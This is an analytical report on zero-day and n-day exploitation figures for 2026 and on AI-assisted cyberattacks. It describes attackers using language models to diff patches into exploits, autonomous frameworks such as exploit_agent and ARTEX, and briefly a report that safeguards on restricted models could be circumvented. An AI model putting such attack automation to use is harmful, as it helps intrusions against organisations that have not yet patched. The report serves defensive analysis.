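From January to August 2026, GTIG counted 141 flaws that were both newly disclosed and in use by attackers, as Greig reported. It had counted 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6.

These totals include n-days as well as zero-days. GTIG attributes the rise to attackers quickly building exploits for serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". It thinks attackers may find it easier to use AI to study a patch than to search for new flaws.

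GTIG will probably not publish its count of zero-days for 2026 until spring 2027, since it published the last two in April 2025 and March 2026. But the total of 141 already limits how large the count for January to August can be. If the 90 zero-days of 2025 are among that year's 127 exploited flaws, 71% of those flaws were zero-days. The table shows what three assumptions would mean for 2026.

| Assumption about the 141 flaws | Zero-days, January to August | Yearly rate | Compared with 2025 |
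|---|---|---|---|
| Every one was a zero-day | 141 | 212 | 2.4 times |
| The share of zero-days was the same as in 2025 | 100 | 150 | 1.7 times |
| Attackers used as many zero-days a month as in 2025 | 60 | 90 | No change |

GTIG's explanation fits the bottom row best, and even the top row is far below a tenfold rise. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figures come from two GTIG reports that may not follow exactly the same rules. The total also stops at the end of August, so it excludes any zero-days attackers used in the autumn.

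### VulnCheck's longer list

VulnCheck keeps a much longer list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). It adds a flaw, however old, when it first sees evidence that attackers have used it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports 884 additions in 2025, and Garrity counted another 495 in the first half of 2026.

VulnCheck also compares the date of the earliest known attack on a flaw with the date the flaw's CVE entry appeared. The table below compares the first half of 2026 with an average half of 2025.

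| Earliest known attack | Average half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE appeared | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days later | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days later | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year later | 160 | 148 |
| All flaws added to the list | 442 | 495 |

The top row comes closest to a count of zero-days. In early 2026, attackers exploited 116 of the 495 flaws (23.43%) on or before the day the CVE appeared. The 2025 figure was 256 of 884 (28.96%), an average of 128 per half-year. The fall from 128 to 116 is small enough to be chance, especially since the number of flaws VulnCheck added each month in 2025 ranged from 32 to 165. The share for 2024 was 23.6%, almost the same as in early 2026.

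The largest proportional rise is in the weeks just after publication, when the number nearly doubled. This supports GTIG's explanation, because in those weeks attackers race to use a flaw before everyone has patched it. Garrity is more cautious. When he groups flaws by the date their CVEs appeared, about 200 from the first half of 2026 had been attacked within 31 days, in line with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The median delay between publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80, though.

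The top row only approximates the number of zero-days, because whether an attack is a zero-day depends on the date of the patch, and VulnCheck uses the date of the CVE. Suppose DockBook's maker releases its patch on 2 April and the CVE entry appears a week later. An attacker who studies the patch and strikes on 5 April is using an n-day, but the top row includes the attack. The top row also misses some zero-days, such as an attack on 5 April when the CVE entry appears on 2 April and the patch a week later. VulnCheck warns that not all attacks on the day of publication are zero-days, since some attackers need only a few hours to act on a published description.

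VulnCheck also affects the figure by requesting CVEs for flaws that never had one, including many in cameras. An attack on such a flaw counts as coming before publication, even though attackers may have used the flaw for years and a patch may have existed all along. VulnCheck published the CVEs for 81 of the 884 flaws in 2025 and 34 of the 495 in early 2026. If all of them were in the top row, removing them would leave an average of 88 per half-year in 2025 and 82 in the first half of 2026, so there would still be no rise.

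### How often attackers use flaws that AI found

Garrity also checked the 1,061 flaws credited to AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which he considers about the same as the 1.4% rate for all flaws.

This result has little bearing on Schmidt's prediction. The list combines Garrity's record of Anthropic's discoveries with data from a Berkeley research project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. It therefore covers only flaws that somebody reported and took credit for, and omits those that criminals found with AI and kept secret. The 14 cases show how often attackers exploit flaws that other people found with AI, such as the one in BeyondTrust's remote support software.

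The comparison with other flaws is also less reliable than it looks. To get 1.4%, Garrity divides all the flaws that attackers started using in the half-year, including some more than four years old, by the number of new CVEs. That implies about 35,000 new CVEs, of which attackers used roughly 200, or 0.6%, within a month. Many of the AI-found flaws had been public for longer than a month, so that isn't a fair comparison either. Attackers may well prefer AI-found flaws, though. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for those flaws could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

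### Different lists, different totals

For 2025, GTIG counted 127 exploited flaws and VulnCheck counted 884, while the US agency CISA added 245 to its public list. VulnCheck includes old flaws and many minor products. About a third of its additions in early 2026 were in software for running websites, including many WordPress add-ons. CISA covers far fewer makers, so it misses real attacks. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against VulnCheck's decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

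People also disagree about what a zero-day is. GTIG counts a flaw as one if it was exploited before a patch was publicly available. Other definitions, including the one Greig gives, require that the maker did not yet know about the flaw. The difference matters more as AI finds more flaws and makers take longer to fix them. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that in October, details of an AI-discovered flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, leaked while researchers were racing to patch it, and attempted attacks surged. Any attack before the patch would make the flaw a zero-day under GTIG's definition, but not under those that require the maker to be unaware of it.

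Even a consistent count of flaws doesn't show how many attacks took place. Breaking into a modern phone can take three or more zero-days, so a single operation can add several to the count. Many attackers can also use the same flaw. The three flaws that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, saw most often in its 2025 investigations all began as zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. At least two groups used the one in Microsoft SharePoint before the patch, and three more used it afterwards.

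### Minus seven days

Mandiant estimates that attackers in 2025 exploited flaws an average of seven days before the patch was released. The average was one day before the patch in 2024 and 63 days after it in 2018. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the 2025 figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

The average time from patch to attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch, because a few spies who secretly exploit flaws for months beforehand can lower it a lot. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it. The average is minus seven days, although only one of the ten flaws was a zero-day.

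This is one reason Mandiant's average can be minus seven days while VulnCheck's median for the same year is plus 120. The median is the middle case, so a few extreme ones hardly affect it. VulnCheck also measures from the CVE instead of the patch, and its list includes many old flaws that attackers only recently started to use.

AI also contributed little to the decline from 63 days to minus seven. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful break-ins still came from basic human and organisational failures.

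### Attacks that nobody has noticed

GTIG counts a zero-day in the year the flaw became public, so one that attackers started using in 2026 and defenders find in 2027 will count towards 2027. Totals for past years also grow. GTIG first counted 75 zero-days for 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds drop in zero-day exploitation in 2024* (2025), and has since raised the number to 78. This 4% increase includes only attacks that someone eventually discovered.

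Zero-day counts are least complete for routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, which often can't run the software that detects intruders. GTIG counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and believes the real number was higher. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them a hidden way back in, stayed for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Many organisations keep their activity records for only 90 days, so by the time they discover the intruder, the records that would show how he got in are gone, and a zero-day may never be counted.

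A tenfold rise in attackers' use of zero-days from 2025 to 2026 could have gone unnoticed only if detection had become much worse. The number that GTIG knows about has grown by a factor of 2.4 at most, so defenders would be catching less than a quarter of the share they caught a year earlier. Such a drop is hardest to believe for criminal attacks, because someone who wants a ransom has to contact the victim. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, 44% of victims learned of the break-in from the attackers. Spies don't need to contact their victims, and if AI has mainly been supplying zero-days to them, much of the evidence from 2026 may not surface until late 2027.

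## Why most AI-assisted attacks use flaws already patched

Attackers who use AI mostly exploit flaws that already have patches. They can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and many machines remain unpatched long after its release. AI shortens the time between the patch and the attack. The claim that most AI-assisted attacks use patched flaws rests on investigators' judgement, because nobody seems to have published a count that separates old flaws from new ones.

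### What a patch gives away

An attacker who compares DockBook before and after its patch only has to read the lines that changed, instead of searching the whole program for a flaw that may not exist. People have compared versions this way for decades, but it used to be slow because a skilled person had to read every change, and most changes in a typical update have nothing to do with security. A language model can read them in minutes and pick out the ones that look like security fixes.

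Attackers gain by building exploits quickly because fewer machines remain unpatched each day. Suppose 10,000 warehouses run DockBook, and a tenth of those still unpatched install the patch each day. An attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit finds about 420 warehouses still unpatched, while one who needs a single day finds 9,000. A zero-day would have let the faster attacker target all 10,000, only 1,000 more, and he would have had to find the flaw himself. Real customers patch less evenly than this, and some never do, so the slow attacker would find more victims, but the fast one would still reach most of the warehouses he could have attacked with a zero-day.

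A criminal who will take any victim does better with n-days, flaws that already have patches, but a zero-day is still worth the trouble for a spy targeting one ministry that installs every patch within hours. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that GTIG thinks attackers may prefer to use AI on patches, partly because the material on a patched flaw is finite.

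Some attackers don't even study the patch. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined one attacker whose AI agent had accidentally exposed its files on the internet. The agent looked for weaknesses in its targets, downloaded exploit code published by others, and tried it. This can happen fast. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for companies' mobile devices, that attackers exploited within 24 hours of the publication of code demonstrating it.

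When defenders use AI to find flaws, they also give attackers more patches to study. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had expected something like this, and its forecast has so far been more accurate than Schmidt's. Looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC wrote that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and that attacks on systems without the latest fixes would increase. It also took new flaws seriously, and expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted research into flaws and exploits.

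### BeyondTrust and PaperCut

The AI agent Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software. Greig reported that one group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 13 February, the day after Schmidt spoke in Munich.

The six groups seem to have had different aims. Between them they stole data, gained higher privileges on the machines they had entered, and installed SparkRAT, a program for controlling a computer remotely. They also installed cryptominers, which use the victim's computer to earn digital currency. GTIG calls the groups "threat clusters", meaning sets of activity that appear related, so two of them could turn out to be the same people.

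In this case, AI is known only to have been used to find the flaw. GTIG has not shown that any of the six groups used AI to exploit it, and they may not have needed to. Even in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, BeyondTrust's customers had less than a week to patch.

A case from late August provides better evidence of AI in the attack itself. Attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers and used them as zero-days. Once the flaws were public, security researchers, including some at Huntress Labs, used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, attackers launched a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits they had built with language models. GreyNoise, the security company that tracked the campaign, found that in one case the attackers went from their first foothold to administrator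 control of the victim's whole network within minutes, Riley reported.

### The server that Google found

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. On 16 November it reported one, exploit_agent, which it had found on a server the operator had left open to the internet.

According to Riley, exploit_agent continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identifies a likely flaw, one of several language models drafts an exploit, and the system runs it without waiting for a person. The settings file had a comment in Russian for whoever installed the system, with instructions to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

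The server held stolen data, so someone's attacks had worked, but some of the data may have come from password-guessing scripts that were also on the server. Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Some of the AI-written exploits in GTIG's report failed. Another script removed rival attackers' webshells (hidden pages through which an intruder controls a website's server), which suggests several attackers were competing for the same poorly maintained sites.

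GTIG also described attackers using free tools made for penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack it and report what they find. One attacker used a tool called CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another adapted a tool called PentAGI and scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia between late August and early October. These tools automated individual steps of an intrusion, but not all of it.

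Google said in its statement on the report that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

### The PHP scare

The AI-discovered PHP flaws that leaked in October came closest to the event Schmidt predicted. The two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every PHP version from 5.4, released in 2012, to 8.5.11 as affected. The patch came out on 21 October.

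The earliest attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came on 17 October, four days before the patch, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded its first attempt on the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the patch. Its decoys can't be broken into, so they recorded only attempts. Mass activity began shortly after the patch came out, which again fits the economics of n-day attacks.

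By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. The German agency BSI found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Japan's banks went offline anyway, Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). The headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* still described the situation on 26 October.

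Real break-ins followed, on a modest scale:

- Intruders got password data and the secrets behind two-factor codes from a European government body, with signs that they were using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).
- A suspected Chinese group used an AI-assisted exploit to take over 25 servers and enter a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, put the number at 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.

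In November another flaw, phpAfterShell, reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026). On 3 December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The damage was serious, but millions of attempts compromised only a few dozen machines and breached two government networks. The precautions may partly explain why so few attempts succeeded. It is also too early to be confident, because many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and OffSeq lists no fix for versions older than 7.4.

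PHP2Shell probably adds two zero-days to the year's total under GTIG's definition, if attempts before the patch count as exploitation. The confirmed break-ins seem to have happened after the patch.

### The autumn surge

The NCSC's statements help to date the rise in attacks. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), by late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Experts at that time still saw no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. On 24 November the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

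The last two statements can both be true, because attacks can rise markedly and still lag far behind the number of newly found flaws, which had grown enormously. Victims also take weeks to notice and report a break-in.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses used were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). But attacks had become less expensive, because anyone could combine a free attack framework with a cheap open model or illicitly resold access to a better one.

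The framework that came up most often was ARTEX, another open-source penetration-testing tool, released in July. Its operator sets a goal, and the software divides the goal into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next, against many targets at once. Following reports of abuse, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, no longer hosted it after 8 October, but many copies already existed. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

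On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. "Super intelligence" is the term an executive order prescribes for AI. The announcement names no victims and doesn't give the number of incidents. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. According to Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026), CISA, like the NCSC, said the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not which vulnerabilities attackers target.

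Switzerland also confirmed its first intrusions aided by an AI agent. Italy described a system of six agents that compromised large numbers of machines within hours. One agent assigned tasks and the other five carried them out. Otto also reported that investigators had linked these frameworks to breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, a non-profit that runs university entrance tests.

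Many of the "known" weaknesses in these warnings are not software flaws. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, a kind of password for programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. Microsoft described how a Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX to attack customers of the software company ConnectWise. Its agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts and took over identities used by ConnectWise's applications. In several cases the group had privileged access within three hours. No patch would have stopped somebody signing in with a valid identity, so these attacks resemble zero-day attacks even less than n-day attacks do.

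The speed is easier to establish than the success rate. CrowdStrike, a security company, linked another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, to an ARTEX campaign in October against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The attackers planted malicious software at nine of them, fewer than one in twenty.

Investigators may also be seeing an unrepresentative sample. GTIG and the NCSC say the frameworks are noisy, sending bursts of requests that defenders can recognise. An attacker who used a model in private to find a new flaw, then broke in quietly by hand, would leave few signs of AI. Sophos says that AI assistance often doesn't show in the records of an attack, and that the true share of attacks that use it is probably higher than any security company can prove. The evidence that AI-assisted attackers mostly use known flaws is therefore strongest for the clumsier ones.

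### The outages of November

The surge coincided with a series of breakdowns that looked like a cyberwar. In November, Microsoft 365, United and Delta Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency's classified internal network had disruptions. The Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the country and lifted the ground stop on 14 November.

Officials said that neither hostile governments nor criminal gangs caused the outages. The likely cause was the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), an interview with its cyber specialist Adam Segal. A hurried patch can break other software that depended on the old behaviour. Segal said the aviation outage also "seems to have been" some type of update. This is an outside expert's impression, not an investigation's finding.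 But there is no evidence of an attack, so the ground stop shouldn't be counted as an AI-assisted attack.

Officials attributed most of the disruptions to technical faults, but Skinner noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident in the same weeks. Segal also distinguished the outages from the apparent hacks of the FBI and the CIA, which so far look more like espionage or data theft than attempts to shut anything down.

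### Links to the wars in Ukraine and with Iran

None of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks appears to have a confirmed link to the fighting in Ukraine or the US-Israeli war with Iran. Segal said some of the attacks on American agencies "might have been" by Iranian hackers, who would be more interested in disruption than most hackers, but that investigators were still working out who was responsible.

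On the Russian side, the nearest candidate is an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, which *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) described as Russian-aligned. Alignment with Russia is not evidence that the stolen information served the war. The Russian comment in exploit_agent's settings is even weaker evidence of a link to the war, since criminals also write in Russian and French entertainment sites are unlikely targets for an army. An intruder in the US aerospace sector might well be seeking military secrets, but GTIG did not tie that intrusion to either war.

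The better-documented state operations of the autumn appear to be Chinese. States account for a large share of the most serious attacks, with or without AI. Computer Weekly reported that Horne blamed hostile states, including Russia, China and Iran, for three-quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure. The NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, before ARTEX was available.

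## Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

AI helps defenders most when they own the code, can repair it themselves and control the machines it runs on. It helps much less at a hospital that has to wait for somebody else's patch and then for a chance to switch the equipment off. Schmidt leaves defenders out of his prediction, although they have the same tools as attackers. Those tools have made flaws much quicker to find and, in some companies, quicker to fix. But in 2025, the latest year with large-scale figures, customers installed fixes more slowly than in 2024.

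Researchers call this question the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

### From finding a flaw to shipping a patch

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch, test it, ship it and get customers to install it. AI has sped up the first step most. Project Glasswing alone has produced almost 38,000 candidate flaws, far more than anyone has checked.

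People still do much of the work of confirming flaws that AI reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Maintainers who receive the raw findings have to do that sorting themselves. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, the backlog forced curl and the company HackerOne to close programmes for reporting flaws.

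Patching speed depends a lot on who owns the code. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Companies using its Claude Security tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because many of the 2,100 flaws may have been minor.

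Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public record of Glasswing fixes leaves out any flaw that a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches in its own product. The record therefore makes defenders look slower than they are.

Testing is harder to speed up because a patch must stop the attack without breaking anything else, and an AI agent can easily block attacks by breaking the server. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents. The defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attackers got in 28.3% of the time. But when a defender also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

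Defenders need more reliable tools than attackers do. An attacker whose exploit fails on nine machines out of ten can move on to the next machine, but a patch that crashes one machine in ten could close a factory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that AI tools are hard to adopt in sectors where reliability is essential because there are no standard ways to check their quality. Hurried patching probably caused November's outages.

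A finished fix may still not reach customers. Many projects maintain several versions at once, and someone has to copy a fix from the newest code into the older versions that people run. The security researcher Roi Nisimi calls the missing copies "backport gaps". Bressers (2026) says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that looking for them used to be very hard and is now very easy. That helps maintainers, but attackers can run the same search.

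Open-source projects have a further difficulty because their fixes are often visible before the new version is released. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can use these fixes to build working exploits, so keeping a flaw secret until release protects users less than it did. Madhavapeddy wants projects to release faster. Some large companies already ship far more fixes, and Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

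### Installing the patch

The best figures on installation come from a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company. The 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations and looks at flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which organisations have most reason to fix. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* quotes the main results. The last row of the table comes from the security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with over a billion records (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

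| Flaws on CISA's list | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median number an organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |
| Share still open after 28 days (Qualys) | 27% | 35% |

Defenders fixed more flaws in 2025 than in 2024, but the number to fix grew faster. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, and its total rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Going by its percentages, defenders fixed about 343 million within 28 days in 2025, 59% more than the 216 million in 2024. About 47 million, or 9% of the total, look unlikely to be fixed any time soon.

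Qualys also reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it, unchanged from the year before. This is probably much shorter than Verizon's 43 days because Qualys times each machine separately, while Verizon counts the days until an organisation has patched every machine, including the last one, which may be all an attacker needs.

Verizon suggests that the figures may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process in which people have to rank the flaws, approve each change and wait for a maintenance window. Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools won't close the gap, and that software has to install patches automatically. Qualys sells products for that, but the diagnosis is plausible, because even if an AI agent writes a patch in a minute, the patch still has to wait for the maintenance window.

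Hospital equipment takes far longer to patch. In *Operation Patchlight*, Brundage puts the average time to apply critical updates to it at 491 days. Rob Joyce, former head of the US National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate, expects Google and other big technology companies to cope with the flaws AI finds. But he told Cybersecurity Dive that "we suck at patching" and that much technology is unsupported or has nobody who can install a patch.

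AI probably didn't cause the slowdown in 2025. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says the data predate the latest models. Exploited flaws had become the most common way into victims' systems, at 31% of breaches. Verizon's researchers blamed this more on organisations' inability to keep up with patches than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). AI then led to many more patches for organisations that were already behind. CISA now tells federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

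### A product with 1,000 flaws

Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws, and its maker finds and fixes 300. If attackers then find 50 of the original 1,000 at random, about 15 will already be fixed, and the other 35 will still be unknown to defenders. Without the maker's work, all 50 would have had no patch, so a customer who installs every update is better off.

A customer who installs none of the fixes is worse off. Attackers can still use all 50 flaws they had found, and they can now study the published fixes for another 285. If they build exploits for one in ten of those, they can use about 78 flaws against him.

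Whether customers gain on average depends on how many have not installed the fixes. Under the one-in-ten assumption, the average number of usable flaws per customer falls below 50 only if fewer than about a third of customers are unpatched. If attackers can exploit every published fix, that limit drops to 5%. AI makes patches easier to study, which pushes the limit down toward 5%.

Changing how fast each side works has a less obvious effect.

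| | Fixed by the maker | Found by attackers | Found by attackers and unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 50 | 35 |
| Both sides twice as fast | 600 | 100 | 40 |
| Both sides three times as fast | 900 | 150 | 15 |
| Only attackers three times as fast | 300 | 150 | 105 |
| Maker finds 900 but fixes only 300 | 300 | 50 | 35 |

When attackers and the software's maker both double their speed, customers are slightly worse off, but when both triple it, customers are much better off. Attackers find more flaws as they speed up, but the maker also removes flaws faster, and eventually few are left to find. So software could become less safe for a while and then safer than before, even if AI helped both sides equally throughout.

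The last row resembles the Glasswing backlog. The maker knows about 30 of the 35 unpatched flaws, but attackers can still use them.

The example rests on two large assumptions. The first is that attackers search at random. If both sides use similar models, they may find many of the same flaws. If 40 of the attackers' 50 flaws were among the 300 already fixed, only 10 would be left. The second is that the supply of flaws runs out, although programmers, and now AI models, introduce new ones every day.

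*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) drops the second assumption. It models flaws as a queue, in which new flaws keep arriving and each one leaves when someone patches it. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, the queue stays about the same length, but successful attacks happen more often. If only the attackers use AI, the queue grows substantially. So when new flaws keep arriving, an equal speed-up never brings the safer period shown in the table.

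*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a second model, in which speeding up only one step of finding and patching flaws may not help. In its numerical example, AI makes patching faster, but finding flaws then becomes the bottleneck and the number of exploits grows without limit. At Glasswing, patching is still the bottleneck.

None of these counts measures damage directly. A spy who needs one way into a ministry may not care whether 35 flaws are available or 50. Fewer flaws make his search longer and more expensive, but he is shut out only when the number gets close to zero.

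### What the experts expect

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has the most encouraging figures. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers started using rose by 10%. Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) has a similar result for the second quarter. Serious new flaws doubled in a year, from 4,268 to 8,539, but the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40. Garrity concluded that AI's effect on attacks had been "real but modest", and that giving defenders better models was more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

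Those figures could mean that defenders had an advantage or that attackers had not yet caught up. Garrity warned that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure. His other work makes the second explanation more likely for open-source software, because it shows that few of Glasswing's findings there are marked as fixed, and patches that had not been written can't have held attackers back. His figures also stop at the end of June, before AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn.

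Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski gave a much more pessimistic forecast in March. Mandia founded the security company Mandiant, Stamos has been chief security officer at several large technology companies, and Adamski was executive director of US Cyber Command. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) reports that they expect two to three years of upheaval. Mandia called it "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two", and Stamos said "at least two to three years".

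Their argument is based on speed. Mandia said that one attacker can create work for millions of defenders, and that AI multiplies this effect. His new company, Armadin, builds AI agents that break into networks, and he said these agents could evade software that detects intruders in under an hour. His work there gives him first-hand evidence, but he also has a commercial interest in the argument.

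Stamos said AI was finding flaws at an exponential rate but could not yet reliably produce attacks that get past the protections in modern processors. He said that might take another six months or a year. This was too cautious, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build working exploits, eleven days after the article appeared. The wider forecast runs until at least 2028, so it is too early to judge, though the autumn's attacks are consistent with it.

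Others expect a hard transition and then safer software. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), by a group of American experts, says that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, because finding flaws and building exploits are easier to speed up than coordinating a response across a large organisation. In the long run, the group thinks defenders could check, repair and monitor their systems continuously. Their view of their whole network would also give them an advantage that attackers would find hard to copy. Paul England, a co-author, called the long-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026). Another co-author, Nadya Bliss, warned that security will keep getting too little attention unless companies have a reason to pay for it.

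Anthropic takes much the same view and adds that developers will be able to catch mistakes before they release a program. Users would not need to install patches for mistakes caught this way. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. In September 2025, CNAS, a Washington think tank, judged that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, but warned that this might not last.

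These positions overlap more than they appear to. Garrity was describing the first half of 2026 and left open what would come later. Mandia, Stamos and the National Academies all expect attackers to do well for a while. The clearest test between Garrity and the pessimists is whether attackers in 2027 start using many more of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If they don't, it will be hard to argue that the numbers were low only because of a delay.

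Stamos and the optimists differ mainly on how many flaws are left. He fears that each new generation of models will find hundreds more in the same basic software, and that the world may have to rebuild much of it in safer programming languages, which "nobody is doing". Firefox offers some support for this, since Mythos Preview found many more flaws in the browser after Mozilla had already searched it with Claude Opus 4.6. But that result doesn't prove that the supply is endless. The optimists would have better evidence if a still stronger model searched the repaired browser and found very little.

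The long-term hope for defenders also depends on installing fixes faster, and installation slowed in 2025. Better models can help speed it up, but someone still has to let them change a working system.

### Who gets the strongest models

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting their most dangerous models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, saying that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The head start favours organisations that were already good at patching. A large software company with early access can repair products that billions of people use, but a small hospital doesn't benefit until it installs the repairs.

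Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) describes a US executive order of 2 June that invites companies to share powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a report that someone could get round their safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

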